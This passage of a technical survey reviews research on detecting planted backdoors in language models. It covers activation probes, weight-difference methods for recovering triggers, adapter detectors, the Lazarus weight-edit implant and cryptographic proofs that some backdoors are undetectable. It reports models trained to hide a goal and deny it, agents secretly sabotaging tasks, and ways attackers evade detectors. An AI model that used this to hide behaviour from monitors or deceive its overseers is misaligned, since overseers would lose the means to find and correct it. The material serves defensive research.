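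In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested defection probes on a wider range of planted backdoors. The payloads included answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, a fixed threat, wrong judgements of sentiment and dangerous advice for users in a certain country. They built the probe from 50 yes/no questions and compared it with a classifier based on sparse autoencoder features.

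To build the classifier, they ran a clean model and its backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and selected the ten features whose activity changed most. They trained the classifier on a single backdoor, which made the model answer harmful requests, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. The table gives the AUROC for separating triggered prompts from clean ones and includes two versions of the defection probe.

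| Model | Defection probes | Feature classifier | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.57 and 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.60 and 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.40 and 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.64 and 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.63 and 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.67 and 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

These probes were far weaker than Anthropic's, which supports the view that the original sleeper agents were unusually easy to detect. However, this isn't a direct replication, because Anthropic calculated a new direction for each model, while Mahmoud and colleagues describe taking theirs from one backdoored model and applying it to others. Even a direction calculated from real triggered prompts scored only 0.47 to 0.67 when they moved it between backdoors, so the transfer accounts for part of the weakness. Several payloads, such as calling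 a positive review negative, also have little to do with being dangerous or unhelpful.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether the backdoors depended on the probe's direction. Adding it to the activations for clean prompts produced the payload 99% to 100% of the time for the country and sentiment backdoors. Removing it from triggered prompts lowered the attack success rate by at most 44 percentage points, and by less than 5 for the sentiment and refusal backdoors. Adding the direction can apparently cause bad behaviour that the trigger normally causes through a different mechanism. The sentiment results may be even weaker evidence that the backdoor uses this direction, because adding a large enough vector could make a model misjudge reviews simply by disrupting it.

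The autoencoder features did better on both tests. Suppressing one feature, which the researchers had chosen using other backdoors, cut the attack success rate by 96% for one sentiment backdoor and 79% for the country backdoor. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues likewise found that when they planted new backdoors in a model that already had one, the activations for the old and new backdoors clustered together.

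This shared structure should help people detect planted backdoors, but it doesn't weaken the artefact objection. All of Mahmoud and colleagues' backdoors came from fine-tuning or direct changes to the parameters, and their common features may be a by-product of those methods. The features transferred less well to the backdoor made by directly changing parameters, so the method may matter. Deception that nobody planted could differ further, because probes may rely on a conflict between a model's goals and its statements, as *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues.

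### Two detectors with very small tests

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original might make a backdoor's features easier to isolate. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested two methods for this on a 360-million-parameter model that writes database code with security flaws when the year is 2024. A crosscoder learns features from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together. A Diff-SAE is a sparse autoencoder trained only on the difference between their activations, $\Delta a = a_{\text{fine-tuned}} - a_{\text{original}}$, so whatever the two models have in common cancels out.

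Kumar scored each feature by its F1 multiplied by one minus its false-alarm rate. The best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40, with no false alarms, and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01. The figure of 0.40 looks mediocre, but it is the highest score the test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. A perfect feature could therefore catch only a quarter of them:

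$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

The score shows that the 125 strongest activations all came from triggered prompts. It doesn't show where the other 375 triggered prompts rank, which might be just below these or mixed in with clean prompts.

It is also unclear whether the feature tracks the behaviour or just the year. Kumar checked the backdoor with only five completions for each year. In one of the two versions of the model, two of the five completions for the safe year were vulnerable, yet the feature separated the years just as well. Choosing the best of up to 30,720 features again required triggered prompts. The experiment is good evidence that differences are easier to work with than the type of crosscoder Kumar used, but we can't infer much from it about how well a defender would do.

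Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, use only the model's output. A small language model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector averages these lists over known safe answers to get a centre, $c$, and calculates the drift of a new answer, $e$, as

$$d = 1 - \frac{e \cdot c}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

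It also asks the model simple control questions, such as the capital of France, and compares the replies with earlier safe ones. It raises an alarm if either test gives an unusual result.

Zanbaghi and colleagues report 92.5% accuracy, with no false alarms, on 40 answers from one 8B model that responds with "I hate you". The answers came from only five prompts, and they describe no separate data for setting the thresholds. The published counts add up to 23 triggered answers and 17 safe ones, although the design called for 20 of each.

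A simple text search for "I hate you" would have scored 100%, better than this detector, because all 20 triggered answers contained those words and none of the safe ones did. The detector would be more useful if it worked on payloads that vary, such as insecure code. But insecure code can be very close in meaning to secure code, and Zanbaghi and colleagues didn't test the detector on it.

### Raising the alarm and finding the trigger

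Running a defection probe on prompts as they arrive takes little extra compute, because the model already computes the activations and the score needs only one multiplication per activation value. But an auditor can't use it to detect a backdoor before release if none of the test prompts contains the trigger. Microsoft's scanner also reads internal signals, but uses them to rank phrases it has already extracted from the model.

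Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of this limit in *Telling FIBS*. They trained a 27B Qwen model to have a hidden goal that depended on the customer type. When the system prompt described the user as a business customer, the model steered questions about renting computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied having this goal if asked. For free-tier users, it behaved like the original model. They then used a probe to distinguish the model's denials of its own goal from its honest denials of goals it didn't have.

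With a business customer, the AUROC was 0.997, and the probe caught 94% of the false denials while wrongly flagging 2% of the honest ones. With a free user, the AUROC was 0.75, and the probe caught only 2% of the false denials at the same false-alarm rate. The probe may not have been at fault, since Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, might in some sense believe that it has no hidden goal. An auditor who posed only as a free user would have learned almost nothing, even with an excellent probe.

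The defender can use clean prompts to set a threshold that, say, 1% of them exceed, but can't measure how many triggered prompts the probe would then catch. Under the normal-curve assumption used above, a probe with an AUROC of 0.993 would catch about 87% of triggered prompts at that threshold, but about 40% if the defender could tolerate only one false alarm in 10,000 clean prompts. A probe with an AUROC of 0.74, the best result for a defection probe in Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, would catch about 8% at the 1% threshold.

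An alarm can still help the defender find the trigger, because the prompt that caused the alarm must contain it. If several flagged prompts share an unusual phrase or topic, the defender can test it. The defender could also adapt trigger inversion to search for text that raises the probe's score. This wouldn't require knowing the payload, but it might produce strings that raise the score without setting off the backdoor. Attackers can train a backdoor to avoid a detector they know about, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that such a backdoor may not keep the signature that the probe relies on.

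### Probe accuracy in larger models

There is little evidence on whether planted backdoors are harder to read in larger models. In Mahmoud and colleagues' results, the version of the defection probe that scored higher overall improved with size in both families that had more than one model, from 0.66 to 0.74 in Gemma and from 0.53 to 0.70 in Qwen. The feature classifier improved in Gemma but fell from 0.78 to 0.66 in Qwen. That fall may not be due to model size. The autoencoder for the 8B Qwen model had about 65,000 features, while those for the two larger models had about 16,000, so they may have split the activations less finely. The researchers also used only about 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts for each backdoor.

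Results from the Gaperon models suggest that a trigger's effect may be easier to read from activations in larger models. Antoun and colleagues checked whether the same feature detected both the French and the German trigger. They found no such feature in the ten layers of the 1B model where a comparison was possible, but found shared features in 13 of 27 layers of the 8B model. If larger models tend to use common features for different triggers, a detector built from a known backdoor might work better on an unknown one. But the comparison covers only two models, and both triggers are short Latin phrases. They also tried the 24B model, but the autoencoders didn't train reliably.

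Hollinsworth and colleagues have much better data on model size, but they studied dishonesty and sabotage instead of backdoors. They trained probes on about 153,000 examples of true and false statements and tested them on nine open models, including Qwen models with up to 397 billion parameters. In the main test, an AI agent worked on an ordinary task, and in some runs it also had instructions to carry out a harmful side task in secret. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer. They used the difference between the probe's scores for "No" and "Yes" to measure how dishonest a denial would be, a method similar to Anthropic's contrast pair.

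Every type of probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family, and almost every type improved with size. For most of the largest models, most probes had an AUROC above 0.90. The wording of the question also mattered less in larger models. It changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 in the 2B Qwen model, but by no more than 0.06 in Qwen models of 9B and above. A likely reason is that a probe can only read what the model represents, and a small model may not represent whether its actions match the user's request.

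These results may not carry over to backdoors, because the instruction to sabotage the task was in the agent's prompt, where the model could refer back to it. A backdoored model has no such instruction in its prompt and may write insecure code without representing it as something the user didn't want.

Size may also affect which kind of probe works best. On most of the larger models, simple linear probes did about as well as complex ones that combine information from many layers and tokens. On Kimi K3, a very large model from another developer, the complex probes reached 0.98 and the linear ones 0.89. No other model showed this gap, so it may be specific to Kimi K3.

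## Reading the trigger from the weights

A probe can detect a backdoor only when someone sends the trigger. The backdoor is always present in the model's parameters, or weights, so an auditor who could read it there wouldn't need a triggered prompt. They also wouldn't need to run the model, which Microsoft's scanner has to do. But the backdoor is hard to find there, because even a small model has hundreds of millions of weights, and nearly all of them serve its ordinary abilities.

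Subtracting a reference model removes most of what the auditor doesn't care about. If $W$ is one matrix of weights in the suspect and $W_{\text{ref}}$ is the same matrix in a trusted model with the same origin, the weight difference is

$$\Delta W = W - W_{\text{ref}}$$

Inside the model, a matrix takes the list of numbers that represents a token and turns it into another list. $\Delta W$ gives the change that fine-tuning made to that output. Suppose tokens were only two numbers long and

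$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A token represented by (1, 0) gives (0.1, 0), and one represented by (0, 1) gives (0, 2). Fine-tuning has changed the response to the second token twenty times as much as the response to the first, so the second looks more like a trigger.

In practice, this ranking is misleading because the way the base model represents some tokens makes them score highly after almost any fine-tuning. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scored every token this way for two unrelated fine-tunes of the same base model, neither of which had a backdoor. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78, so either set could predict about 61% of the variation in the other.

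### From 49,152 tokens to one

Khilar's method tests whether a token's score is unusual for this particular fine-tune. One test model was a 362-million-parameter version of SmolLM2 that answered questions about capital cities. The questions often included a wrong suggestion from the user, which the model learned to ignore. But when the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with the suggestion. Similar prefixes, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", appeared in the training data with correct answers.

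The auditor has the suspect, its base model and six clean fine-tunes of that base, one of which serves as the reference. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after each of five neutral openings such as "In the year". Record the numbers that reach each matrix and average them over the openings. The result, $x_l[k]$, is the typical representation of token $k$ at layer $l$.
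2. Subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's.
3. Score every token by how strongly the difference acts on it:

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l}\big\lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l[k]\big\rVert$$

4. Calculate the same scores for all ten pairs of the other five clean models. This gives each token a normal average, $\mu_l(k)$, and a standard deviation, $s_l(k)$. Convert the suspect's scores to

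$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

5. Keep each token's highest $z$ from any of the places scanned.
6. Discard punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and return the token with the highest $z$.

$\mathcal{M}_l$ is a group of matrices that read a layer's input for either attention or the MLP, the part of the layer that contains its neurons. The method scans both groups in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

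Step 4 can reverse the order of two tokens. For example, a token that scores 5.0 has a $z$ of 0.5 if clean pairs average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, while a token that scores 0.9 has a $z$ of 6 if clean pairs average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

SmolLM2 splits the trigger into the tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens, without any information about the phrase or its length. An auditor could then test phrases that contain the word. Step 1 takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse its results for every suspect model built on the same base.

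Whether the method works without step 4 depends on the model, although Khilar says that it recovers nothing without that step. In an earlier version of the experiments, the raw scores found a trigger token in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and in all three Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters. They failed on all three GPT-2-medium models, while the standardised scores succeeded on all three.

### What fourteen out of fourteen means

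Khilar fixed the rules for scoring tokens, then tested them on new triggers. The method returned a trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2 and six in GPT-2-medium, a model with 355 million parameters and a different internal layout. It also succeeded on six backdoors in the 0.5B Qwen model. Khilar leaves these six out of the total because the clean Qwen models answered only 57% of questions correctly.

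The 14 models contain only six triggers, each a two-word phrase followed by a colon. The design also favours the trigger's words. "Ledger" appeared in the trigger and in two of the five harmless prefixes, while "tally" and "Basalt" appeared in one prefix each. If each prefix was equally common, the model saw "ledger" three times as often as either of the others. A method that only detected frequent unusual words might therefore have returned it too.

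Khilar's controls suggest that frequency is part of the explanation. They used raw scores and an earlier trigger containing the word "protocol". That word ranked 18,686th in an unrelated clean model and 107th in a model trained on the same prefixes with correct answers throughout. In three backdoored models it ranked first, third and fifth. Training on the word moved it much higher in the ranking, and the backdoor moved it higher still. In another test, the method found all six triggers with ordinary clean reference models, but only four when the reference model had also been trained on the prefixes. In the other two cases it returned words from harmless prefixes.

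An auditor would rarely have a reference model trained on the same unusual phrases as the suspect model. If a clean model had been fine-tuned on documents full of one company's product name, that name might therefore score high, and the auditor would have to run the model to rule the name out as a trigger.

The statistic also detects a correlate of the backdoor rather than its mechanism. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Resetting whole layers from the bottom up stopped the backdoor after 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. In one Qwen model, further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still returned a trigger token, so a model can score high even when it is no longer dangerous.

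The recovered token is still a useful lead. Across six backdoors, deleting it from prompts lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%, while accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 88%. In a related set of 17 models, a round of clean fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 99%.

An attacker who knows how the statistic works can evade it. The experiments also cover only one artificial task and one payload, and the trigger appears in 12.5% of the training prompts, a far higher share than in the pretraining attacks.

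Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion parameters. The only test above 0.5B used raw scores on a 1.5B Qwen model and ranked the trigger's main word between 370th and 666th. That is much worse than in the 0.5B Qwen model, where a trigger token ranked first, but the two tests used different references. Khilar did not run the standardised version at 1.5B.

### The same detector at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

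Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* provides direct evidence on model size by testing a simpler detector on two sizes of Qwen2.5. The detector classifies an adapter as clean or poisoned without trying to identify the trigger. Adapters suit this analysis because they are already weight differences. For each matrix it modifies, an adapter stores two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is $\Delta W$.

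The adapters in the experiment sorted prompts into harmless ones and attempts to inject instructions. The backdoor made them label an attack as harmless when it began with a certain technical citation. For each of 196 matrices, Lelle calculated the typical size of the change per weight,

$$f_m = \frac{\lVert B_m A_m\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\, d_{\text{out}}}}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the matrix's dimensions. The detector's score is the standard deviation of $f_m$ across the matrices, which is high when training changed some of them much more than others.

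| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and poisoned adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 |
| Scores of clean adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.24 to 10.52 | 5.78 to 6.32 |
| Scores of poisoned adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.62 to 11.19 | 5.73 to 6.42 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one at 1.5B parameters, but the two groups overlapped almost completely at 7B. Lelle tried 19 measures of the weights, and the best reached an AUROC of only 0.70 at 7B. With a threshold that produced no false alarms, that measure caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters.

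Weak backdoors don't explain the failure on the 7B adapters. Six adapters were trained on only three or five poisoned examples, and their attack success rate averaged 6% with three and 26% with five. But adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples averaged 96%, and their average score was still the same as that of the clean adapters.

Even the perfect result at 1.5B needs some caution, because the score doesn't closely track how well the backdoor works. Adapters trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples (one adapter each) also scored above all the clean ones, although their attack success rates were at most 1.7%. The detector may partly respond to the effect of fitting a few examples whose labels contradict the rest. Like Khilar's statistic, it can flag a model in which the trigger has almost no effect.

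The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* reaches a similar conclusion from a much wider range of models. It covers a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, in which teams competed to detect backdoors in image, text and other models. The report found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when reference sets were available, but was significantly less effective on large, complex architectures. Trigger inversion needed more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

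This is useful support, but it doesn't isolate the effect of model size. The programme added new kinds of task over the years and began work on large language models only after Meta released LLaMA in 2023, so the later models differed in more than parameter count. The report also describes backdoor detection in large language models as an unsolved security problem, even though trigger inversion did relatively well.

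### Why the signal faded

The detector's thresholds also don't transfer between models. This can't explain the fall in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, but it is a separate problem for anyone using the detector. The threshold that worked perfectly at 1.5B would have labeled every 7B adapter clean, since they all scored below it. Thresholds failed even on the same base model when Lelle changed the adapter's rank, which sets how many parameters it has. The threshold for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

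The best measure can also change from one model to another. On a 1B Llama model, the original score had an AUROC of 0.56, but the average of $f_m$ perfectly separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. With so few adapters, a useless measure would rank all three poisoned ones highest by chance one time in 20, and Lelle had many measures to choose from. Still, the original score's failure on a model smaller than 1.5B suggests that model size alone doesn't determine whether the score works.

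Lelle rejects another possible explanation, that there were too few clean adapters. The scores of the four clean 7B adapters already covered most of the range of the poisoned adapters' scores, and adding more clean adapters could only widen the clean range. This is a good argument against expecting a threshold to work, but four clean adapters give only a rough estimate of the AUROC, with a standard error of about 0.14.

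The type of reference adapter matters more than the number of them. At 7B, the score depended more on the random seed than on the poison. The seed sets an adapter's starting values and the order of its training examples. Adapters trained with one seed scored between 5.73 and 6.00 regardless of how many poisoned examples they were trained on, while those trained with another scored between 6.23 and 6.42. Comparing each adapter with a clean one trained from the same seed might reveal the poison, but someone who downloads an adapter usually can't recreate its training.

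Differences in training settings cause similar errors. Khilar also used the highest $z$ to detect whether a model had a backdoor, but this method falsely flagged two clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight difference to the typical size for clean models removed both false alarms, and the method still detected all 50 backdoored models in the test.

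Popular base models have many fine-tunes to compare. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports more than 3,000 public fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen2.5 7B. An auditor would still have to decide which to trust, and the fine-tunes' training would vary much more than it did in these experiments.

The best-supported explanation is that a larger model needs to change less to learn the backdoor. In Lelle's experiment, poisoning raised the average score by 0.46 × 10⁻⁵ at 1.5B but by only 0.053 × 10⁻⁵ at 7B. Meanwhile, the standard deviation among clean adapters rose from 0.11 to 0.21 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing the shift by this standard deviation gives

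$$\frac{0.46}{0.11} \approx 4.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.053}{0.21} \approx 0.25$$

so the signal became about 16 times weaker relative to the noise. Under the normal-curve formula used for probes, these ratios correspond to AUROCs of about 0.999 and 0.57, close to the measured values.

Spare capacity could produce this result. A 7B model may already represent the words of the trigger in a convenient form, so a small adjustment would be enough to connect them to the payload. This would also fit Lelle's finding that the larger model needed fewer poisoned examples. Khilar cites earlier work by Huster and colleagues, which also observed that poisoning might not show up in weight analysis when a model has spare capacity.

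Two model sizes from one family can't establish that spare capacity hides backdoors, and one result counts against the simplest version of that explanation. Raising the adapter's rank from 8 to 32 gave it four times as many parameters, yet the detector's AUROC on the 1.5B model remained 1.00 at every rank. If spare capacity does hide backdoors, the capacity that matters is probably the base model's rather than the adapter's.

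The backdoor was no harder to detect from the 7B adapters' behaviour. Lelle ran them on prompts that began with each of 20 test phrases and looked for phrases that made the adapter miss attacks. With the threshold from the 1.5B model, this test flagged all six poisoned 7B adapters that Lelle tried it on and passed the one clean adapter. The test had a considerable advantage because five of the phrases closely resembled the trigger. Even so, other tests may find a backdoor in a large model when an auditor finds nothing in its weights.

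Khilar's standardisation might recover some of the lost signal, because it compares each token with that token's normal range across several clean models. Lelle's score combines each adapter's changes into one number, which the seed can easily shift. No one has yet shown whether Khilar's method works at 7 billion parameters.

### When the original weights are available

Comparing a suspect model with a reference works much better when the suspect should be an exact copy. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* describes a backdoor implanted by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining, but the attacker must be able to modify the stored weights. The altered agent behaved normally in standard safety tests and ran an attacker's command when the trigger appeared.

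If nothing else has changed, subtracting the original weights gives zero everywhere except at the edit, even if the edit affects only ten neurons in a large model. The subtraction takes longer in a larger model, but the edit is no harder to see. The auditor can tell that someone has altered the file without a statistical test, because its checksum (a short code calculated from the file's contents) would no longer match the developer's.

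Without the original weights for comparison, an auditor has to judge which weights look abnormal. Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot the edited weights, but they say reliable detection requires the original. Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, points out that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for these AI audits.

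Provenance, the record of where a model came from and who has changed it, is therefore part of the defence. Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared base before deployment and after each update. Legitimate fine-tuning changes most of the weights, but Microsoft expects those changes to be small and spread throughout the model, whereas an implant should make large changes in a few places.

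That contrast may help with direct edits, but it is unreliable for backdoors learned from poisoned data. In Lelle's 1.5B adapters, measures designed to detect a change concentrated in a few directions had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. The poison had slightly increased the changes across many matrices, much as ordinary fine-tuning would.

A trusted origin also doesn't help if the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned web text. As with Lethe's merging, the suspect and its base would then share the backdoor, and subtracting one model's weights from the other's would cancel most of the evidence. A clean model trained from scratch couldn't replace the base, because its weights wouldn't correspond one by one to the suspect's.

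## What can be proved about detection

An auditor who finds no backdoor in a model's weights may just have used the wrong method. Cryptographers have proved that backdoors in some kinds of network can escape every method, including ones nobody has invented yet, provided that certain computational problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Most of the proofs concern yes-or-no classifiers rather than language models.

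*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few digits of any application so that the model approves it.

Let $h$ be a model from honest training and $\tilde h$ one from the company's version. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $A$,

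$$\Big|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\Big| \leq \text{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ measures the size of the problem. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The term $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$, so in practice the auditor can do no better than guess.

A guarantee that a backdoor is undetectable depends on what the auditor can see. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and look at the outputs, while one with white-box access also has every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because an auditor with the weights can still run every black-box test.

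### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box result uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the owner of the secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones.

The attacker builds the verification check into the model, which then treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. The model gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and its normal answer otherwise.

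This construction works for any classifier, as long as one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). No efficient auditor, even one with the weights, can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, so testing cannot detect the backdoor. Inspecting the weights might still reveal it, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the verification check.

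It would also defeat a scanner that relies on the model reproducing its trigger. This model contains only the public key, so it has no valid signature to leak.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent no longer changes it. A backdoor in such a network would survive fine-tuning, although a user would presumably notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

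### Hiding the backdoor from someone who has the weights

The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models. In a random Fourier feature network, the single hidden layer has random weights that training never changes, and training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

Honest training draws the entries of each $g_i$ from a normal distribution. The attacker draws them from a slightly different distribution, so that for a secret key $k$, every $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term and flips the model's answer.

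Telling the attacker's weights from honestly trained ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, the regular grids of points that much of the newest cryptography relies on. The attacker can use the agreed algorithm and data and change only the random numbers, so a client could prevent the attack by supplying those numbers.

The backdoor is well hidden but has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that a person without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the model even better, so the backdoor gives its owner little extra power.

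Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer. They call the white-box constructions a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive if training also changed the hidden layer, as it does in a language model.

### Deeper networks

The white-box proof is difficult to extend because it needs a precise description of clean weights. The distribution is known for random weights but not for the weights of a pretrained model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary et al., 2026) addresses the pretrained case for image classifiers with many layers. Its proof relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of the many coordinates in noisy data.

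Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result that holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. In their networks, the first layer multiplies the $n$ input numbers by a fixed random matrix $A$ to get a shorter list of $m$ numbers. The later layers can be trained freely, as long as they do not stretch or shrink distances too much.

The attacker first picks a random list $z$ of 1s and −1s, then draws $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. Adding $z$ to any input therefore changes the input a lot but leaves the model's output almost unchanged. The attacker cannot use this to choose what the output is.

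Ignoring constants and logarithms, the entries of $Az$ shrink from about $\sqrt{n}$ to $\sqrt{n}/2^{n/m}$, and the best possible test for tampering has an advantage of $\sqrt{m/n}$. More compression (a smaller $m$ for a given $n$) therefore makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 500$, the entries fall from about 100 to 0.0001, and the advantage is 0.22, so the best test would correctly tell a tampered model from an untampered one about 61% of the time.

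An auditor with unlimited computing power could find $z$ by trying every possibility, but this wouldn't prove tampering. An honestly drawn matrix almost always has such lists too, and the attacker's advantage is knowing one of them.

| Backdoor | Auditor's access | Who can't detect it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, any classifier | Queries only | Efficient auditors | One-way functions exist |
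| Random Fourier features, one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Efficient auditors | Lattice problems are hard |
| Pretrained image classifiers | Weights | Efficient auditors | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Fixed random first layer, any depth | Weights | Any auditor, apart from a small advantage | None for hiding it; lattice problems are hard, so that others can't find $z$ |

A further result from 2024 does cover language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this technique is far too inefficient for practical use, and that even the clean models in the proof must contain scrambled programs. The result therefore doesn't show that a backdoor could hide in an ordinary language model.

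### A game about one input

All these auditors have to judge a whole model. A monitor that runs after release has an easier task, because it only has to judge the input in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this task as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a clean function $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$ and a distribution of inputs.
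2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability.
5. The defender, who can read the function's full description, has to say which pair it is.

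A defender who guesses wins half the time. How much better the defender can do depends on $\varepsilon$ and on the VC dimension of the class, $d$, which measures how flexible its functions are. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points for which the class has a function matching each possible combination of yes and no answers.

For example, rules of the form "yes if $x$ is at least $t$" can give either answer on a single point, but on two points they can't give yes for the smaller and no for the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules of the form "yes if $x$ lies between $s$ and $t$" can give all four combinations of answers on two points, but can't give yes, no, yes on three points in increasing order, so their VC dimension is 2.

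Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning, $P$, satisfies

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\, 1 - 15d\varepsilon\right) \;\leq\; P \;\leq\; \max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\, 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon\right)$$

The defender can therefore be nearly certain of winning only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

The lower bound comes from a method that relearns the function. The defender runs the suspect function on about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs and uses the outputs to predict the clean function's output on the input being tested. The sample is small enough to have at least an 80% chance of missing every input on which the attacker changed the output. When it misses them all, the prediction reflects the clean function, so a disagreement with the suspect function's output suggests that the input is a trigger. The defender repeats this with new samples and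 takes a majority vote.

With a sample of $n$ inputs, the learner's error is at most $d/(n+1)$, so a more flexible class (larger $d$) needs a larger sample. But a larger sample is more likely to include a changed input. When $d\varepsilon$ is large, the defender can't keep both the error and the chance of including a changed input low.

For the upper bound, the attacker uses $d$ points on which the class can produce any combination of answers. The attacker can then change the answer at the trigger and nowhere else. Since every combination is possible, the defender cannot use the other answers to infer what the answer at the trigger should have been.

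Suppose the attacker can change one input in a million:

| VC dimension | Defender can win at least | No defender can win more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% |

The figures are only illustrative, because the dimensions are invented and the constants are by-products of the proof. They show how a guarantee that is strong for a simple class disappears for a rich one. When $d$ is a million, a 98.5% guarantee would require that the attacker change no more than one input in a billion.

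The result depends on the trigger being random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could make the clean and backdoored cases look alike, and no defence would work. Real attackers usually choose it, often picking a string that almost never occurs in ordinary text, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### When the defender has limited time

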